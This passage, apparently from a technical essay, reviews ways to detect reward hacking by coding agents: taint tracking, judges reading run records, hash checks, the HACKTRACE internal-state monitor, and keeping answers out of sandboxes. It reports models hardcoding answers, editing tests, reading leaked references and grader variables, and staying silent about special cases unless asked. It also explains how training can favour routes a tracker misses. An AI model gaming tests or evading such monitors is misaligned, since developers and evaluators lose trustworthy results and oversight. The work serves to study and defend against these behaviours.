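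Fifty of the other 65 passes failed the regrading or the repeat runs, which do not test where the answer came from, so not all 65 were cheating. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared all four checks, and unstable scores were the main reason for failure. The method accepts an answer with no visible computation if the task allowed a direct answer, and its verdict "gamed" does not imply an intention to cheat.

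The paper acknowledges that the search for origins can miss an invented value if the agent writes it through code that it runs, because the value then looks computed. The researchers tested this by inserting the reference value into runs that the method had cleared. The method flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which executed code had written it.

The four-line program also writes its submission through executed code, so this search would probably clear it. A value tracker would catch it if the label survived the call to `int`. If the model instead remembers the answer from its training data and types it into a file, the tracker has no labelled data to follow. The search can still flag the answer, because the agent typed it without computing it.

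In Gomez's study, agents worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests or checkers. The evaluation software compared hashes of the test files before and after each run, and GPT-4o read the submitted code. A run counted as reward hacking if the files had changed or GPT-4o found a hardcoded answer.

A hash shows that an agent edited a file, but not that it read one, so only the judge can help detect the use of leaked answers. The judge sees the final code but not the agent's commands, so it may not be able to tell whether a suspicious constant came from the test file or from an example in the problem statement. A label on the test file's contents could show whether a command had displayed them to the model.

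Edits to test files are a different problem from leaked secrets, but Gomez's audit of them illustrates the fourth step. In 70 of the 95 runs with edited files, the submitted solution was correct. In only 10 did the audit confirm that the edited tests had passed a wrong solution. (The remaining 15 were failures that the tests still caught, or cases the audit couldn't settle.)

Ghosh compared a language-model judge against a set of fixed rules on the same 55 cheats and 202 honest passes. The rules used a record kept outside the sandbox, which included every command and the kernel's network counters.

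| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The rules flagged five honest runs. All five had tried to reach the network, so the record was accurate, but those attempts were not why the runs passed. The rules also missed cheats whose special case did not repeat a recognizable value from the tests. A value tracker would also have had trouble catching these cheats, because the models read the visible tests and then wrote the special cases into the code.

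The judge could rely on the final report because the models admitted what they had done. When Ghosh asked for a report, the models named the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. Asking the model is therefore an easy check, though it may stop working if training penalizes the admission. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record as evidence, but that the record can't replace the judge. Taint labels could be part of that record.

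*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model while it writes the code. For each piece of text, the model computes long lists of numbers called internal states. HACKTRACE uses small classifiers to find patterns in these numbers that accompany shortcuts, such as hardcoded outputs or edited tests. It can also use simple features of the finished files.

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by the small model Qwen3-8B, and tested the monitor on problems that were not in its training data. The combined version caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of the other attempts, and added about 8 milliseconds. Its average AUC was 0.997, so it nearly always scored a shortcut higher than an attempt without one at the same problem.

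How much an alarm proves also depends on how often the model takes shortcuts. The prompts included the instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and about a fifth of the attempts contained a shortcut. With a prompt that did not suggest shortcuts, the rate on problems with read-only tests was about 1%. At that rate, half of the monitor's alarms would be false if its error rates stayed the same.

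HACKTRACE could detect a hardcoded answer that the model copied from the screen, which a value tracker would miss, but it would not identify the file the answer came from. To use it, testers also need access to the model's internal states, which companies rarely give outsiders.

Classifiers trained to recognize every attempted shortcut did so reliably. On problems with editable tests, classifiers trained only on successful exploits had an AUC between 0.133 and 0.650 for recognizing attempts, where 0.5 is chance. Before building a detector, testers therefore have to decide whether they want to detect forbidden behavior or undeserved scores.

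### Why not keep the answer out of the sandbox?

A sceptic could say that all this work is needed only because of a design mistake, since the reference answer should never have been in the sandbox. If generated code can't reach the answer, the testers don't have to prove that the answer influenced the output.

*sudo L7* describes a benchmark that applies this approach strictly. The benchmark has 60 software-engineering tasks, and a language model grades the agent's work against 1,287 hidden criteria. The evaluation software copies the criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends. During its turn, the agent has no project history beyond the starting commit and can connect only to its own model.

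Wang and colleagues removed the whole Git history from their tasks after finding that agents still exploited the remaining history when only the solution commits were hidden. They also added the security tests only at scoring time, in a fresh container.

These measures protect the answer while the agent works, but the submitted code may run again during scoring. In *sudo L7*, the grader runs in the agent's own container and can run the submission after the criteria have arrived, so the submission could in principle search for them. The benchmark guards against some forms of interference by recording signs of tampering, such as altered system packages. Grading in a fresh container doesn't solve this problem by itself if the hidden tests and the submission can read each other's files.

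The extreme case is a grader that shares a process with the submission. OpenAI's o3 found a reference result among the grader's variables, and the policy that Gomez gave to agents explicitly prohibits taking reference answers from the call stack. But testers can often separate the grader from the submission, and then this example supports redesigning the grader more than it supports taint tracking.

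Credentials are a better argument for tracking. If the task requires a program to use an online service, the testers can't simply leave out the access token. They may be able to put a relay outside the sandbox that adds the token to each request, so the program never holds it. This works for simple web requests, but a program that has to sign or decrypt data itself may need a secret key in memory.

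Testers can also overlook a source. Wang and colleagues found that agents had recovered reference code from installed Python packages, including packages belonging to the agent's own software. In the FORALL-LEAN-AGENT evaluation, restricting one copy of a project left other local copies accessible. But a tracker would miss overlooked sources too, unless it labelled everything outside a permitted list.

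For ordinary reference answers, the objection is convincing, so testers should remove the answer first and use tracking to check for copies they missed. Removal has drawbacks, however. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that blocking web access can hide useful context, since some bug reports contain links and images that the agent then can't open.

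### Labels as a training signal

A model's developers may run generated code in the same kind of sandbox during training and reward the model when its submission passes. If a labelled answer reaches the submission, they could cancel the reward or only alert a person.

Canceling the reward is meant to keep the model from learning that copying works, but the tracker catches only some routes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it catches 80% of copied answers and that a pass earns a reward of 1. Copying then earns 0.2 on average. If the model can solve 30% of the tasks honestly, honest work earns 0.3 on average and looks like the better strategy.

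But individual routes can differ from the average. A direct copy earns 0 because the tracker catches it every time, while a copy through an untracked child process might earn 1 every time. A model that tries both will receive more reward for the second, so training will make that route more common. Alarms would then become rarer even if the model copied as often as before. Results from training against monitors are mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that a model learned to evade a text-based penalty but not one based on its internal states.

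Canceling rewards based on the process-level detector from the earlier example would also penalize a fifth of the honest passes because of false alarms. The model might learn to avoid opening unfamiliar files, which could make it worse at tasks that require exploring a project.

Raising an alarm without removing the reward doesn't solve the problem either, because training still reinforces every copy that the tracker catches. Developers can instead exclude flagged runs from training until someone has reviewed them. This avoids rewarding detected copies, but undetected ones still earn full reward.

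It is safer to use the alarm to find the exposed secret, remove it from the sandbox and run the task again. That closes every route from the secret, including those the tracker can't follow. If the secret has to stay, developers should keep at least one other check out of the reward, such as rerunning a random sample of passes with different secrets. If the tracker's alarms become rarer but the reruns still find copied answers, training has probably favored the routes the tracker misses.
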